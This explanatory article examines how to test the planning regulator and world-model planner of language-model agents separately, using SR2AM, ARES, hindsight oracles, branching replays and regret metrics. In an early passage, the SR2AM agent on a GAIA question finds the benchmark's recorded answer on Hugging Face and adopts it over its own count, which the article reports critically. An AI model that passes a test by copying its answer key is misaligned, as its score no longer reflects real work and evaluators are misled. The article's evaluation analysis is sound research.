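# Testing the planner and the regulator of a language-model agent separately

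## What are the planner and the regulator of an agent, and why test them separately?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a web browser or a Python interpreter. The model produces only text. *When Agents Fail* (2026) describes the harness, a second program that prepares the model's input, runs the tool calls the model writes and returns the results, including errors. Each turn of this loop consists of an observation, some reasoning and an action. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit.

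In most agents, the reasoning is a single stretch of free text, the chain of thought, and any planning happens within it. Some newer agents divide the work between a regulator and a planner. The regulator decides at each step whether to plan and how deeply, and in some designs it also decides whether to call a tool. The planner proposes actions and chooses among them by considering what each would probably lead to. The two can fail in different ways. The regulator can call for planning when it has no benefit or skip planning that would have prevented a failure, while the planner can predict outcomes that do not happen.

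Developers mostly report end-to-end measures, which score the whole agent: the share of tasks it solves, the number of tokens (word fragments) it generates, and the money it spends. They rarely measure the planner or the regulator separately.

### One search task, step by step

SR2AM (Self-Regulated Simulative Reasoning Agentic LLM) is an agent whose planner and regulator are both easy to see. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript of the agent working on a question from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants. The question is how many nonindigenous crocodiles people found in Florida from 2000 through 2020, and it refers to a US Geological Survey database.

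The agent first writes a sentence or two about what it needs. The regulator then decides whether the agent should write a new plan, continue an old one or act immediately. Deng and colleagues call this part the configurator, and other papers call it a router. Here it chooses a new plan, and the planner writes one with four entries: the current state (figures not yet found), an action (search for the database's documentation), an expected outcome (reliable pages with data on species) and a next action (visit the most relevant page).

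The expected outcome comes from a world model, which is anything that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. In SR2AM, the language model itself makes this prediction in words. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a world model more strictly, as a text generator that takes the history so far and the agent's current action, such as a web search, and returns the observation that should follow. Finally, the actor produces a concrete action, based on the plan if there is one. In this case, it calls the search tool.

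The search brings up the database. After more planning and clicking, the agent counts six Nile crocodiles and one Morelet's crocodile in the period, seven in all. Instead of answering then, it plans another check, expecting to find either more records or confirmation that its list of species is complete. It finds a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, that gives GAIA's recorded answer to the question, which is six. The agent answers six and the grader marks it correct. Two comparison models found the same records, answered seven and failed.

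Deng and colleagues present this as an example of good anticipatory planning, in which the agent checked its result against an authoritative source. The extra plan did improve the score, but the outcome the planner predicted did not occur. In the printed transcript, the agent never corrects its count and only adopts the benchmark's answer. A single "correct" for the whole agent therefore combines a useful decision to plan with a wrong prediction.

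### The three parts in one formula

Deng and colleagues write the agent's choice of action as a product of three probabilities:

$$p_\pi(a_t \mid \hat s_t)=\sum_{u_t,\,c_t} p_\alpha(a_t \mid \hat s_t, c_t)\; p_{\pi_f}(c_t \mid \hat s_t, u_t)\; p_\kappa(u_t \mid \hat s_t)$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the belief state, the agent's picture of its situation at step $t$. The last factor is the probability that the regulator makes the decision $u_t$ in that situation. The middle factor is the probability that the planner produces the plan $c_t$ given that decision. The first factor is the probability that the actor takes the action $a_t$ given that plan. The product of the three is the probability that the agent takes the action through a particular decision and plan, and the sum adds these products over every possible decision and plan.

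A plan $c_t$ is a chain that starts from the current belief state and then alternates between a proposed action and the state predicted to follow it. The number of steps it looks ahead is the planning horizon. An ideal planner would consider every possible sequence of actions, weigh each predicted future by its probability and pick the sequence with the greatest expected progress towards the goal. Nobody can compute that for a web search, so SR2AM approximates it by having the model write one plan in a single pass. The model may compare alternatives without writing them down.

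The formula separates the parts, but they are much less separate in practice, because one network produces them all as stages in one chain of thought. In the smaller of the two SR2AM models, with 8 billion parameters, labelled blocks of text set off the regulator's reasoning and the plans. In the larger one, with 30 billion, the regulator's deliberation is the free text before the plan, the plan follows the word "Plan:", and "Plan: None" records a decision to skip planning. On a physics question, for example, the agent's Python script failed because it lacked an import; the agent wrote "Plan: None" and ran a corrected script.

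That format came from training examples. For the larger model, Deng and colleagues collected solved tasks from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much bigger language model. An annotating model then marked the steps in each finished transcript that called for a plan and wrote the plans in. It could see how each task continued, but it was instructed not to copy specific later results into a plan and was allowed to use placeholders instead. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the generating model receives the verified path to the answer and must describe the coming steps in abstract terms. A model trained on such examples may learn to write text that resembles a forecast without learning to predict what will happen. For example, almost any competent search would fulfil the expectation "reliable pages with data on species".

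The model was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This stage did not directly train the forecasts either. A correct answer earned 1 in the proper structure and 0.8 in a faulty one, while a wrong answer in the proper structure earned 0.2. The reward did not depend on whether the predicted states were accurate or whether the decision to plan was wise.

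### What the published results measure

The evidence for SR2AM comes from 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, table analysis and web research. Its larger model answered an average of 71.3% of questions correctly on the first attempt (Pass@1). With the same tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion parameters) scored 73.2% and Kimi-K2.5 (about a trillion) scored 70.9%. MiroThinker-v1.5, an agent of SR2AM's size that reasons without a regulator, scored 74.2% but generated 11,295 reasoning tokens per task, compared with SR2AM's 5,518. These results are good evidence that the agent as a whole is efficient.

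Deng and colleagues came closer to testing the design itself. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model on two sets of examples from the same teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, one structured as regulator and planner and the other with ordinary reasoning. The structured examples gave a Pass@1 between 1.2 and 3.5 points higher on 300 held-out questions, averaged over six runs. The two sets also differed in how they were made, because GPT-4.1 had to reconstruct the ordinary reasoning from o4-mini's actions. And because the comparison tests the whole structure at once, it cannot show which part produced the gain.

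In the paper's ablation study, the experimenters removed one component at a time. They altered the larger model's training examples, retrained the model and tested each version three times on 330 questions, 30 from each benchmark.

| Version of the 30B model | Reasoning tokens | Pass@1 (%) | Correct in at least one of three tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, before reinforcement learning | 4,925 | 66.6 | 79.4 |
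| Without free-form reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8 | 66.1 |
| Unstructured text in place of simulated states and actions | 4,602 | 65.2 | 78.5 |
| Without the option to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| Without the shortened plans for web tasks | 4,829 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
| Teacher's original reasoning only | 3,844 | 65.3 | 78.5 |
| Complete, after reinforcement learning | 5,414 | 72.8 | 82.4 |

This version of SR2AM clearly loses nearly 20 points without free-form reasoning. Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to the actor. But according to their description of the transcripts, the regulator also deliberates in the free text, so this ablation removes part of both the actor and the regulator.

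The evidence for the planner and the regulator is much weaker. Removing the simulated states lowers the agent's score from 66.6% to 65.2%, and so does removing the option to skip. That difference is about 14 answers in 990 runs. The standard error of the 66.6% would be about 1.5 points if all the runs were independent, and 2.6 points if the three attempts at each question always had the same result. A question-by-question comparison might detect a smaller difference, but the paper reports neither that comparison nor any error bars. Based on these numbers, each part may help a little or not at all.

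Testing on more questions would give a more certain estimate of the gap, but it would still be unclear what the gap means, because the version without simulated states still writes plans in ordinary prose, which can contain predictions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) raises a related objection that ablations that delete a simulation also change how much text the agent reads and how specific that text is, so the difference can't be attributed to the predicted state alone. The complete version used about 10% fewer tokens than the version without skipping, but an agent can also save tokens by skipping the wrong plans.

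The figures on reinforcement learning have the same limit. Reinforcement learning raised Pass@1 on the 330 questions from 66.6% to 72.8%. The average horizon grew by 22.8%, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2.0 percentage points, from 84.4% to 86.4%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to plan further ahead rather than more often, which fits the counts, though most plans stayed short. Plans of two or more steps went from 5.3% of turns to 14.9%. But an agent that skipped planning on a random 13.6% of its turns would have the same planning frequency, and a longer plan may only contain more wrong predictions. No experiment held the horizon fixed while the rest of the agent improved, so the longer plans may have caused the gain in Pass@1 or merely accompanied it.

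One failure reported in the paper shows how little a score helps with diagnosis. The agent was asked for the French equivalent of the Gaulish name "Odobeccus", and the answer, "Sent-du-Bec", was in the first search results. Before reinforcement learning, the agent ran one more search, accepted the answer and was right in all three attempts. After reinforcement learning, it failed all three. It wrote plan after plan to confirm the name in etymological sources, used more than 60 messages, and finally gave the answer without its hyphens.

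Deng and colleagues plausibly blame the regulator for not having learned when to stop. But the planner also kept predicting a second source that never appeared, and with better predictions the further checks would have looked pointless. The printed run scored zero because of the missing hyphens, which were the actor's error. A developer who retrains the regulator because of that score may be fixing the wrong component.

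### The two missing tests

In their section on limitations, Deng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that future work "evaluate configurator and world-model accuracy in isolation". As examples, they propose checking how often the regulator's decisions match those of a hindsight oracle, which always picks the choice that turned out best, and how well the world model's predicted states match the outcomes that the agent then observes. They regard these analyses as complementary and defend accuracy and token counts as the measures that matter most for the problem they set out to solve. They are right when the goal is to choose between two finished agents, but someone who wants to improve an agent needs to know which part is weak.

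The answer may differ from part to part. Qian et al. (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents a world model to consult and found inconsistent results, with performance up to 5% worse in some cases. They attributed this mainly to how the agents decided when to simulate and how they used the predictions. A better world model would not fix poor decisions about when to simulate, and a low task score would not show that those decisions were the problem.

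Other researchers have tested world models by themselves. In *PAN 2* (2026), a world model receives a whole plan that would succeed if carried out faithfully, and simulates it from start to finish without seeing any real results along the way. The final model got through every step of 34.0% of the plans, up from 27.7% after the first stage of training. PAN 2 is a different system from SR2AM, and its test leaves out plans that should fail, but the score measures only the world model.

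As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either test on SR2AM. Sailing Lab's project page, *SR2AM*, lists accuracy, token counts and the changes in planning horizon and frequency. In June 2026, *Critique of Agent Model* (2026), which Deng submitted to Hugging Face, proposed a successor design with a learned regulator and a separately trained world model. Training the world model separately would make it easier to examine by itself, but the abstract mentions no test of SR2AM's decisions or predictions.

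Outsiders could run these tests, because Sailing Lab's model card, *SR2AM v1.0 30B*, offers the weights for download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the transcripts mark every skipped plan and every expected outcome. To test the decisions about whether to plan, an experimenter would need a record of how the same task continues from the same step with a plan and without one. To test the predictions, they would need a rule for judging whether an expectation as loose as "reliable pages" has come true.

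## How can one tell afterwards whether the agent should have planned?

A decision point is a moment in a task together with everything that has happened so far. An experimenter can return the agent to the same decision point and continue the task both with a plan and without one. The difference between the results is the value of planning at that point.

Let $h$ be the history up to the decision point. Let $S$ be 1 if the task ends in success and 0 if it fails, and let $C$ be the cost the agent runs up from that point to the end. The value of planning is then

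$$\Delta(h)=\big(E[S\mid h,\text{plan}]-E[S\mid h,\text{no plan}]\big)-\lambda\,\big(E[C\mid h,\text{plan}]-E[C\mid h,\text{no plan}]\big)$$

The first bracket is the change in the chance of success, and the second is the extra resources used, measured in tokens, seconds or dollars. The weight $\lambda$ converts those resources into units of success. The hindsight oracle plans only where $\Delta(h)$ is above zero. If the regulator has more than two options, such as several depths of planning, the oracle picks the one with the highest chance of success minus $\lambda$ times the resources used.

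The answer can depend heavily on how much success the developer would give up to save tokens. Suppose a plan raises the chance of success from 60% to 68% and adds 4,000 tokens. If the developer would give up one percentage point of success to save 1,000 tokens, the plan is a net gain of four points. At two points per 1,000 tokens, there is no net gain, and at three, the plan is a net loss of four points. A test of a regulator therefore has to state which rate it uses.

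The count of resources used has to run to the end of the task, because a good plan may save several searches later. The first bracket can also be negative. In an ablation in *CHILL-Harness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), forcing an agent to deliberate fully at every opportunity reduced its success rate on GAIA from 71.3% to 27.7%.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, give a similar definition. Their "planning advantage" is the expected future reward with a new plan minus that of continuing with the existing one. From this they subtract penalties for tokens, waiting time and instability, meaning the harm done by replanning too often with poor plans. An experimenter who runs the task to the end should subtract only the penalties for tokens and time. Any instability has already lowered the success rate of the planning branch, so subtracting it would count it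 twice.

### The value of computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this way of valuing thought to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve the decision that follows. Good wanted to use the idea to control search in chess. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied it to programs that play Othello.

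A game-playing program looks ahead by examining possible future positions. Examining each one takes time and helps only if it leads the program to a better move. In the model that Hay and colleagues use, an agent performs $N$ computations and then takes the action that looks best. It receives the expected value of that action minus $cN$, where $c$ is the penalty for each computation. This limits how much deliberation is worthwhile. If complete information would raise the expected result by 0.20 and the penalty is 0.01, an optimal agent performs at most 20 computations on average.

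Calculating the best sequence of computations is usually too hard, so Russell and Wefald valued each computation as if the agent had to act immediately after it. Hay and colleagues point out that this rule tends to make the agent stop too early, because changing its mind often takes more than one computation. For example, if only two agreeing sources could overturn the agent's current answer, the first source seems worthless on its own and the agent never looks for the second. *Learning to select computations* (2017) adds that the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

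In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) showed that their single-step assumption does not hold in general. Their Othello program still soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search that used the same evaluation function, and it examined significantly fewer positions. So a rough estimate of the value of thinking can be good enough to control a program, even if it would be a poor standard for judging one.

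These programs had to estimate the value of a computation before performing it, whereas the hindsight oracle measures that value afterwards from what happened. This raises separate questions about whether it is fair to judge the agent using information that was hidden from it or the results of a lucky run.

### Running the task both ways

Branching means continuing the task from the same decision point under each available choice. Fu and colleagues describe saving a checkpoint that includes the agent's context and memory, the state of its tools and environment, and any files it has produced, then restoring it twice. One branch carries out the step the agent had proposed and the other carries out an alternative. Both then continue under the same policy, with the same model, tools, evaluator and cost accounting. The two branches form one paired replay, and the average difference between their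 results over several replays estimates the effect of the choice.

The experimenters exclude a pair if the checkpoint cannot be restored or the branches cannot be kept separate. They fix the number of replays and the exclusion rules before seeing any results, so that they cannot drop inconvenient pairs afterwards. Restoring a checkpoint is easy in a simulated shop but hard on the live web, where pages change and a booking may be irreversible.

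Two runs from the same checkpoint can also differ by chance, because language models sample their text at random. Fu and colleagues show that, when results lie between 0 and 1 and there is a single alternative, the resulting error after $K$ independent paired replays is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(40)/K}$ with 95% probability. To guarantee an error below 0.10, an experimenter needs 738 pairs. That bound covers the worst case, but even the usual normal approximation gives about 190 pairs when success rates are near 50%. Few experimenters can run that many pairs at a single decision point, but they can spread their replays over many points, which gives a reliable average effect even though the label at each point stays noisy.

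*PORA* (2026) describes a training method that branches in this way between short and long reasoning. From each selected state, it completes the task once with a short reasoning allowance and once with a long one, then compares the final quality and the total processing. A controller then learns to predict when long reasoning justifies using its share of the remaining budget. The resulting agent performed at least as well as one that always reasoned at length, with 50.6% fewer actor tokens on code and 31.2% fewer model requests on mathematics. These results measure the whole agent, but the paired outcomes could also test the controller if the experimenter kept some of them out of training.

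Some branching methods look for only one kind of mistake. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, take a finished run, keep everything up to a plausible intermediate step, force the model to call an external tool there and let it continue to the end. The difference in reward between the two runs shows whether the call would have helped. This suits their aim of making a model try tools it rarely uses, but because the method only adds calls, it can't detect needless ones. A test of a regulator has to force the agent to plan in one branch and prevent it from planning in another.

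### Why the answer depends on what the agent does next

The value of planning depends on the decision point and on how the agent continues from it. A plan has no value if the agent ignores it, and skipping a plan at step five does little harm if the agent will plan at step six anyway. An experimenter can let the agent's own regulator make the later decisions, which measures the value of the choice for the current agent, or forbid any further planning, which isolates the contribution of one plan. The theory of Hay and colleagues assumes the best possible continuation, which nobody can compute for an open-ended web search. Retraining the regulator changes the later decisions, so values measured with the old regulator may no longer hold.

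An ideal oracle would compare whole sequences of choices. With three levels of effort and $T$ steps, there are $3^T$ sequences. An agent needs about 10 steps for a task in WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites, which gives 59,049 sequences. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, an agent at high effort takes about 55 steps, which gives around $10^{26}$ sequences.

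Trying every alternative is possible only in small systems. Chadha (2026), in *A Score Is Not a Policy*, studied a compact neural network, not a language-model agent. In this network, a "worker" refines the answer to a puzzle over eight passes, and a "manager" sets a direction after the first pass. In the main experiment, the manager could replace that direction once, after any pass from two to seven. Chadha ran all six possible timings on the same 3,686 episodes.

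The order of the choices mattered. Keeping the first direction for six passes and the second for one gave a token accuracy 0.92 percentage points higher than keeping the first for one pass and the second for six. Both schedules contain one replacement and the same two durations, so counting replacements could not have distinguished them.

Stopping each branch after a step or two and scoring the state it has reached takes less compute than running it to the end. *LatentHarness* (2026) reports that one-step branches trained a model better than branches run to the final answer, at a third of the training compute. But Chadha found that short branches can mislead. From each state, one branch kept the manager's direction and the other replaced it, and Chadha compared their local scores two transitions later. Replacement scored better in 12 of 114 held-out states, all of them at the earliest opportunity,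 after pass two. But when Chadha forced full runs to replace the direction at that point, their accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 48.8% for replacement after pass four. Anyone who uses short branches should therefore run a sample of them to the end, although, as Chadha notes, this result does not prove that each of the 12 replacements was harmful.

### ARES: labelling one step at a time

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, needed labels for thousands of steps and did not run any branches to the end. Their regulator, which they call a router, is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before each step, it sets the reasoning effort of a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, to low, medium or high. Training the router requires knowing the lowest level that would have been enough at each step.

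The procedure starts from a successful run, whose actions become the reference answers. For the research questions, Yang and colleagues sampled several successful runs at high effort and kept the shortest, reasoning that extra steps make it harder to see how much effort the task needs. For the other tasks, they took runs from existing collections.

They then return to each step, give the model the original history and have it choose an action three times at each level of effort. A reply counts as correct if its action would have the same effect as the reference action, meaning that it calls the same tool with the same key parameters or clicks the same element of a web page. For search queries, another language model judges whether the two mean the same. The label is the lowest level of effort that reliably reproduces the reference action, which in the experiments meant all three times. A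 task of 10 steps needs 90 short replies instead of tens of thousands of complete runs.

In the data for TAU-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, 57% of the 43,358 labels were low and 28% were high. In the WebArena data, 64% of the 1,718 labels were high and only 4% were medium.

A router trained on these labels saved many tokens compared with constant high effort:

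| Benchmark | Success with the router (%) | Success at constant high effort (%) | Reasoning tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench, retail | 54.8 | 54.8 | 35.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 41.3 | 42.7 | 41.8 |
| WebArena | 46.5 | 45.0 | 45.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a saving of 52.7%, comes from a later version of the router, which Yang and colleagues trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded the result of the whole task. The router's success rate on the retail tasks rose to 58.5%.

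The router's results were weaker on the airline tasks. The router trained on labels solved 36.0% of them with 678,000 reasoning tokens, while a constant medium setting solved 42.0% with 98,000. After reinforcement learning, the router also reached 42.0%, using 133,000 tokens. There are only about 50 airline tasks, so a six-point difference is three tasks. Still, a developer who kept the effort at medium would have matched the final router's success rate with fewer tokens.

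The labels have several weaknesses as a hindsight oracle. One is that they treat the earlier steps as correct, because every replay begins from the history of a successful run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the router therefore gets no training signal on how to recover from a poor earlier choice. This gap may be serious, because on WebArena the trained router selected high effort most often when the agent was going back from a page or changing its plan, and a collection of short successful runs probably contains few such moments.

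The procedure also accepts only one action as correct. For web tasks, the judge's instructions require an action to be identical to the one in the reference run, apart from spacing. If the reference run searched a map for "In-N-Out near University of Pittsburgh", a low-effort reply that searched for "In-N-Out Pittsburgh" would fail, even if both searches led to the same page. Such failures push labels towards higher effort. Because the labels measure only whether an effort level reproduces the reference action, a step may be labelled as needing high effort even when the action makes no difference to the outcome.

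Three trials is also a small sample. If low effort reproduces an action 90% of the time, it passes all three trials only 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of such steps receive a higher label or none. A more lenient rule would instead accept effort levels that often fail.

The paper is less clear about steps that no level reproduces reliably. Its method section describes discarding them, while its implementation section describes labeling each one with the lowest level that achieved the highest accuracy. Discarding them leaves the hardest steps out of the training data. Keeping them can label a step "low" because every level was right once in three attempts. Neither treatment shows how much deliberation helped at those steps.

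Finally, the labels accept a lower effort level if it passes the trials and reject it if it fails, no matter how much it saves. The reinforcement learning reward does weigh savings against success. A successful run earns 4.8 if every step used low effort and 4.0 if every step used high effort, and a failed run earns nothing. Constant high effort therefore has a higher expected reward only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.2. On the airline tasks, constant high effort succeeded 38.0% of the time and constant low effort 32.0%, a ratio of 1.19. Low effort therefore had a very slightly higher expected reward, although it solved fewer tasks.

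These objections apply to using the ARES labels to judge a regulator. The labels are still useful for training, as the token savings show. But an agent could match every label and still choose badly, and only whole-task branches would let us detect that.

### Scoring the regulator against the oracle

Once the oracle has made a choice at every decision point, the simplest score is agreement, the share of points at which the agent and the oracle make the same choice. Disagreements are either needless planning, where only the agent plans, or missed planning, where only the oracle plans. The two are worth counting separately because making the regulator more willing to plan reduces missed planning but usually increases needless planning.

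Agreement can be high for an uninteresting reason. If planning pays at only 30 of 100 points, an agent that never plans agrees with the oracle at the other 70. Chance-corrected agreement removes this advantage. The usual version is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from an agent that plans equally often but at random points. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

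Neither measure accounts for how much value a mistake loses. Regret measures this loss as the value of the oracle's choice minus the value of the agent's choice, added up or averaged over the decision points. Researchers have long used it in algorithm selection, the problem of choosing which of several programs to run on a given input. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for that field, calls it the "misclassification penalty" and defines it as the difference in performance between the selected algorithm and the best one.

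Regret alone doesn't show how much improvement was possible. For that, one needs the headroom, which is the gap in value between a fixed simple policy and the oracle. The share of headroom captured is

$$\frac{V_{\text{agent}}-V_{\text{fixed}}}{V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{fixed}}}$$

*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) describes a closely related score. Each entry is compared with a "virtual best solver", which always picks the best algorithm for each problem, and with the "single best solver", the algorithm that performed best on the training problems. The score is the share of the gap between these two solvers that the entry leaves open, so one minus the score is the share captured.

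### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter has measured 100 decision points, each from a different task, so that no choice affects another. After accounting for the resources it uses, planning raises the value by 0.40 at each of five points and by 0.04 at each of 25 others, and lowers it by 0.02 at each of the remaining 70. The oracle gains 2.00 from the five large cases and 1.00 from the 25 small ones, for a total gain of 3.00 over never planning.

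Agent A plans at 20 of the small cases and at 10 points where planning is unnecessary. It gains 0.80 and loses 0.20, for a net gain of 0.60. Agent B plans only at the five large cases and gains 2.00. The table also includes some simple policies for comparison.

| Policy | Agreement | Kappa | Needless plans | Missed plans | Gain over never planning | Total regret | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
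| Never plan | 70% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 3.00 | 0% |
| Plan at 30 random points (average) | 58% | 0 | 21 | 21 | 0.48 | 2.52 | 16% |
| Agent A | 80% | 0.52 | 10 | 10 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 20% |
| Agent B | 75% | 0.22 | 0 | 25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Always plan | 30% | 0 | 70 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 53% |
| Oracle | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 100% |

Agent A agrees with the oracle more often, but agent B captures more than three times as much of the headroom. Correcting for chance gives the agent that never plans a kappa of zero, which shows that its agreement with the oracle is no better than chance. The correction does not help compare A and B, and even widens A's lead, because kappa gives a missed gain of 0.40 the same weight as a missed gain of 0.04. Agent A failed to plan at every decision where planning would have helped much, so its total gain is barely higher than that of an agent that plans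 equally often at random.

*No Panacea in Planning* (2024) examines how to choose among algorithms that find routes for many agents moving at once. It reports that, on real data, good accuracy does not guarantee a small gap to the oracle, and that reaching a small gap usually requires giving up some accuracy.

The example also shows how much the baseline matters. Always planning agrees with the oracle at only 30 points, but it gains 1.60, so it is a much better fixed policy than never planning. If always planning is the baseline, as the competitions' use of the single best solver would suggest, the remaining headroom is 1.40. Agent B captures 29% of it, while Agent A scores minus 71% because its regulator does worse than a rule to plan every time. If needless planning lost 0.05 instead of 0.02, always planning would lose 0.50 overall, and never planning would be the better baseline. An experimenter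 should therefore calculate the results of both policies and use the stronger one as the baseline.

### Ties, timing and small headroom

At many decision points, the agent's choice makes no difference. In the experiment by Chadha, all six timings gave the same accuracy in 53.7% of episodes, and at least two shared the top score in 88.2%. When options tie, agreement depends on which one the experimenter assigns to the oracle. *ReplayLens* (2026), which audits how agents use recorded outcomes, fixes the order in which the oracle considers its options and takes the first of any that tie. It also reports regret alongside agreement. Regret is safer here because choosing a different but equally good option adds no regret.

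Ties also affect how one averages the share of headroom captured. Where the fixed policy is already as good as the oracle, the headroom is zero and the ratio is undefined. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) therefore averages the individual ratios only over cases without ties, and separately reports a ratio of the totals. The two can differ sharply. In the worked example, never planning falls short of the oracle at 30 points. Averaging the ratios over those points gives agent A 67% and agent B 17%, because it weights small and large cases equally and leaves out the needless plans. The ratio of the totals, which corresponds to value gained, gives agent A 20% and agent B 67%.

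A regulator can also score well just from information about how far along the task is. Chadha trained a small model to predict whether replacing the manager's direction would beat keeping it, according to the short branches. The model was right in 95.6% of held-out cases. But keeping the direction won about 90% of all branches, and the held-out exceptions all came after the second pass. A predictor given only the pass number could therefore rank the cases almost perfectly, even though it could not distinguish two states at the same pass. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case for replacement above a random case against, was 0.966. In a language-model agent, planning may often be worthwhile at the first step of a task, so an experimenter should compare the regulator with a rule to plan only at the start and calculate agreement separately for each stage of the task.

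Even a good regulator adds little when the best fixed timing is already close to the oracle. In Chadha's experiment, randomly chosen timing gave an accuracy of 51.79%, the best fixed timing 52.12% and the oracle 52.26%. The fixed timing achieved about 71% of the possible improvement over random, so a better controller could gain at most 0.14 percentage points. Only 7.6% of episodes contributed to that remaining gain, and eight of the 3,686 episodes accounted for half of it. The learned controllers did worse than the best fixed timing in all three training runs, by 2.05, 0.34 and 0.06 percentage points.

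The enumeration covers one checkpoint of one small network, and a web agent that sometimes uses 60 messages to confirm an answer it already has may well have more to gain. But Chadha's recommended order of work applies to both. The tester first finds the best fixed rule, then measures how far the oracle exceeds it, and only then asks whether anything the agent can observe predicts the remaining cases.

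## When does a hindsight oracle set an unfair standard?

A hindsight oracle can make an agent's decisions look worse than they were. It may use information that the agent could not have had, or it may credit a choice with a success that was only luck. Both errors inflate the apparent headroom, but they need different corrections.

### Two closed boxes

Suppose a prize worth 100 is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes. The agent may open only one box, but it can pay 1 to look inside first. Looking stands for planning, searching or any other step that uses resources and yields only information. Guessing earns 50 on average and looking first earns 99, so a sensible agent looks. An oracle that knows where the prize is opens the right box immediately and earns 100. By that standard looking is always unnecessary, so even the best possible agent always disagrees with the oracle about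 whether to look.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, use the same payoffs and warn that a system trained to imitate an all-knowing planner will not learn to gather information, because the planner never does so. An oracle that knows where every object is in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, also has no need to search.

Branching produces a milder version of the problem. The oracle compares the agent's own results with and without looking. Suppose the agent always opens the left box when it doesn't look. If the prize is on the left, skipping the look earns 100 instead of 99, so the oracle skips it. If the prize is on the right, skipping earns nothing, so the oracle looks. The oracle averages 99.5. An agent that always looks agrees with it half the time, and so does an agent that never looks. Regret distinguishes the two, at 0.5 for always looking and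 49.5 for never looking, but no agent could avoid the 0.5.

An information-limited oracle removes that loss by picking the best choice using only what the agent could have known. Let $o$ be everything the agent has observed and $V(a)$ the value of choice $a$. The two oracles are worth

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=E\big[\max_a V(a)\big],\qquad V_{\text{limited}}=E\big[\max_a E[V(a)\mid o]\big]$$

The hindsight oracle makes a separate choice for every hidden situation. The information-limited oracle averages over the situations that fit the observations and makes one choice for them all, so its value can never be higher than the hindsight oracle's. In the branching example, the hindsight oracle's value is 99.5 and the information-limited oracle's is 99. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) draws the same distinction for routers that choose which language model should answer a question, and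 requires the experimenter to declare in advance which information the router may use.

Real observations are often unreliable, which can justify looking more than once. In the original version of the puzzle, by Kaelbling et al. (1998), a tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. After listening once, an agent that opens the door that seems safe loses 6.5 on average. After two matching results, it gains about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two results, or by five if listening is right only 65% of the time. The second result usually confirms the first, so it looks wasted in hindsight. Likewise, whether SR2AM's long search for a second source for "Odobeccus" was excessive depends on how likely the first source was to be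 wrong, and not only on the fact that it was right.

### Planning with perfect information

Planners that assume perfect information are popular because they are much easier to compute. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut called QMDP, which values each action in every possible state and averages the results:

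$$Q(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in that state if the agent can see everything from the next step on.

In the box example, opening either box scores 50 and looking scores $-1+100=99$. QMDP therefore selects looking, although Arora and colleagues state that it would not. But it does so for the wrong reason, because the formula scores actions as if any delay will reveal the prize. If the agent could also wait, with a penalty of 0.5, and learn nothing, waiting would score 99.5 and QMDP would wait forever. Arora and colleagues are therefore right in their broader objection that the formula doesn't account for the value of information.

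QMDP values are still useful as upper bounds. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey of planning when part of the state is hidden, explains that no agent can exceed them and that they are tighter bounds than the value of knowing everything from the start.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, describe a general way to tighten such ceilings. They let the planner use future information but subtract a penalty from its reward for doing so. As *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) explains, the penalty must average zero for a planner that uses only the information it is allowed.

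For the boxes, a suitable penalty for opening one without looking is the prize found minus 50. For an honest guesser, this penalty is 50 half the time and −50 the other half, so it averages zero. An all-knowing oracle that opens the right box immediately earns 100 but loses 50 to the penalty. If it looks first, it has obtained the information legitimately, so it incurs no penalty and earns 99. Looking now gives the oracle a higher score, and the ceiling falls from 100 to 99, which is what an agent can achieve.

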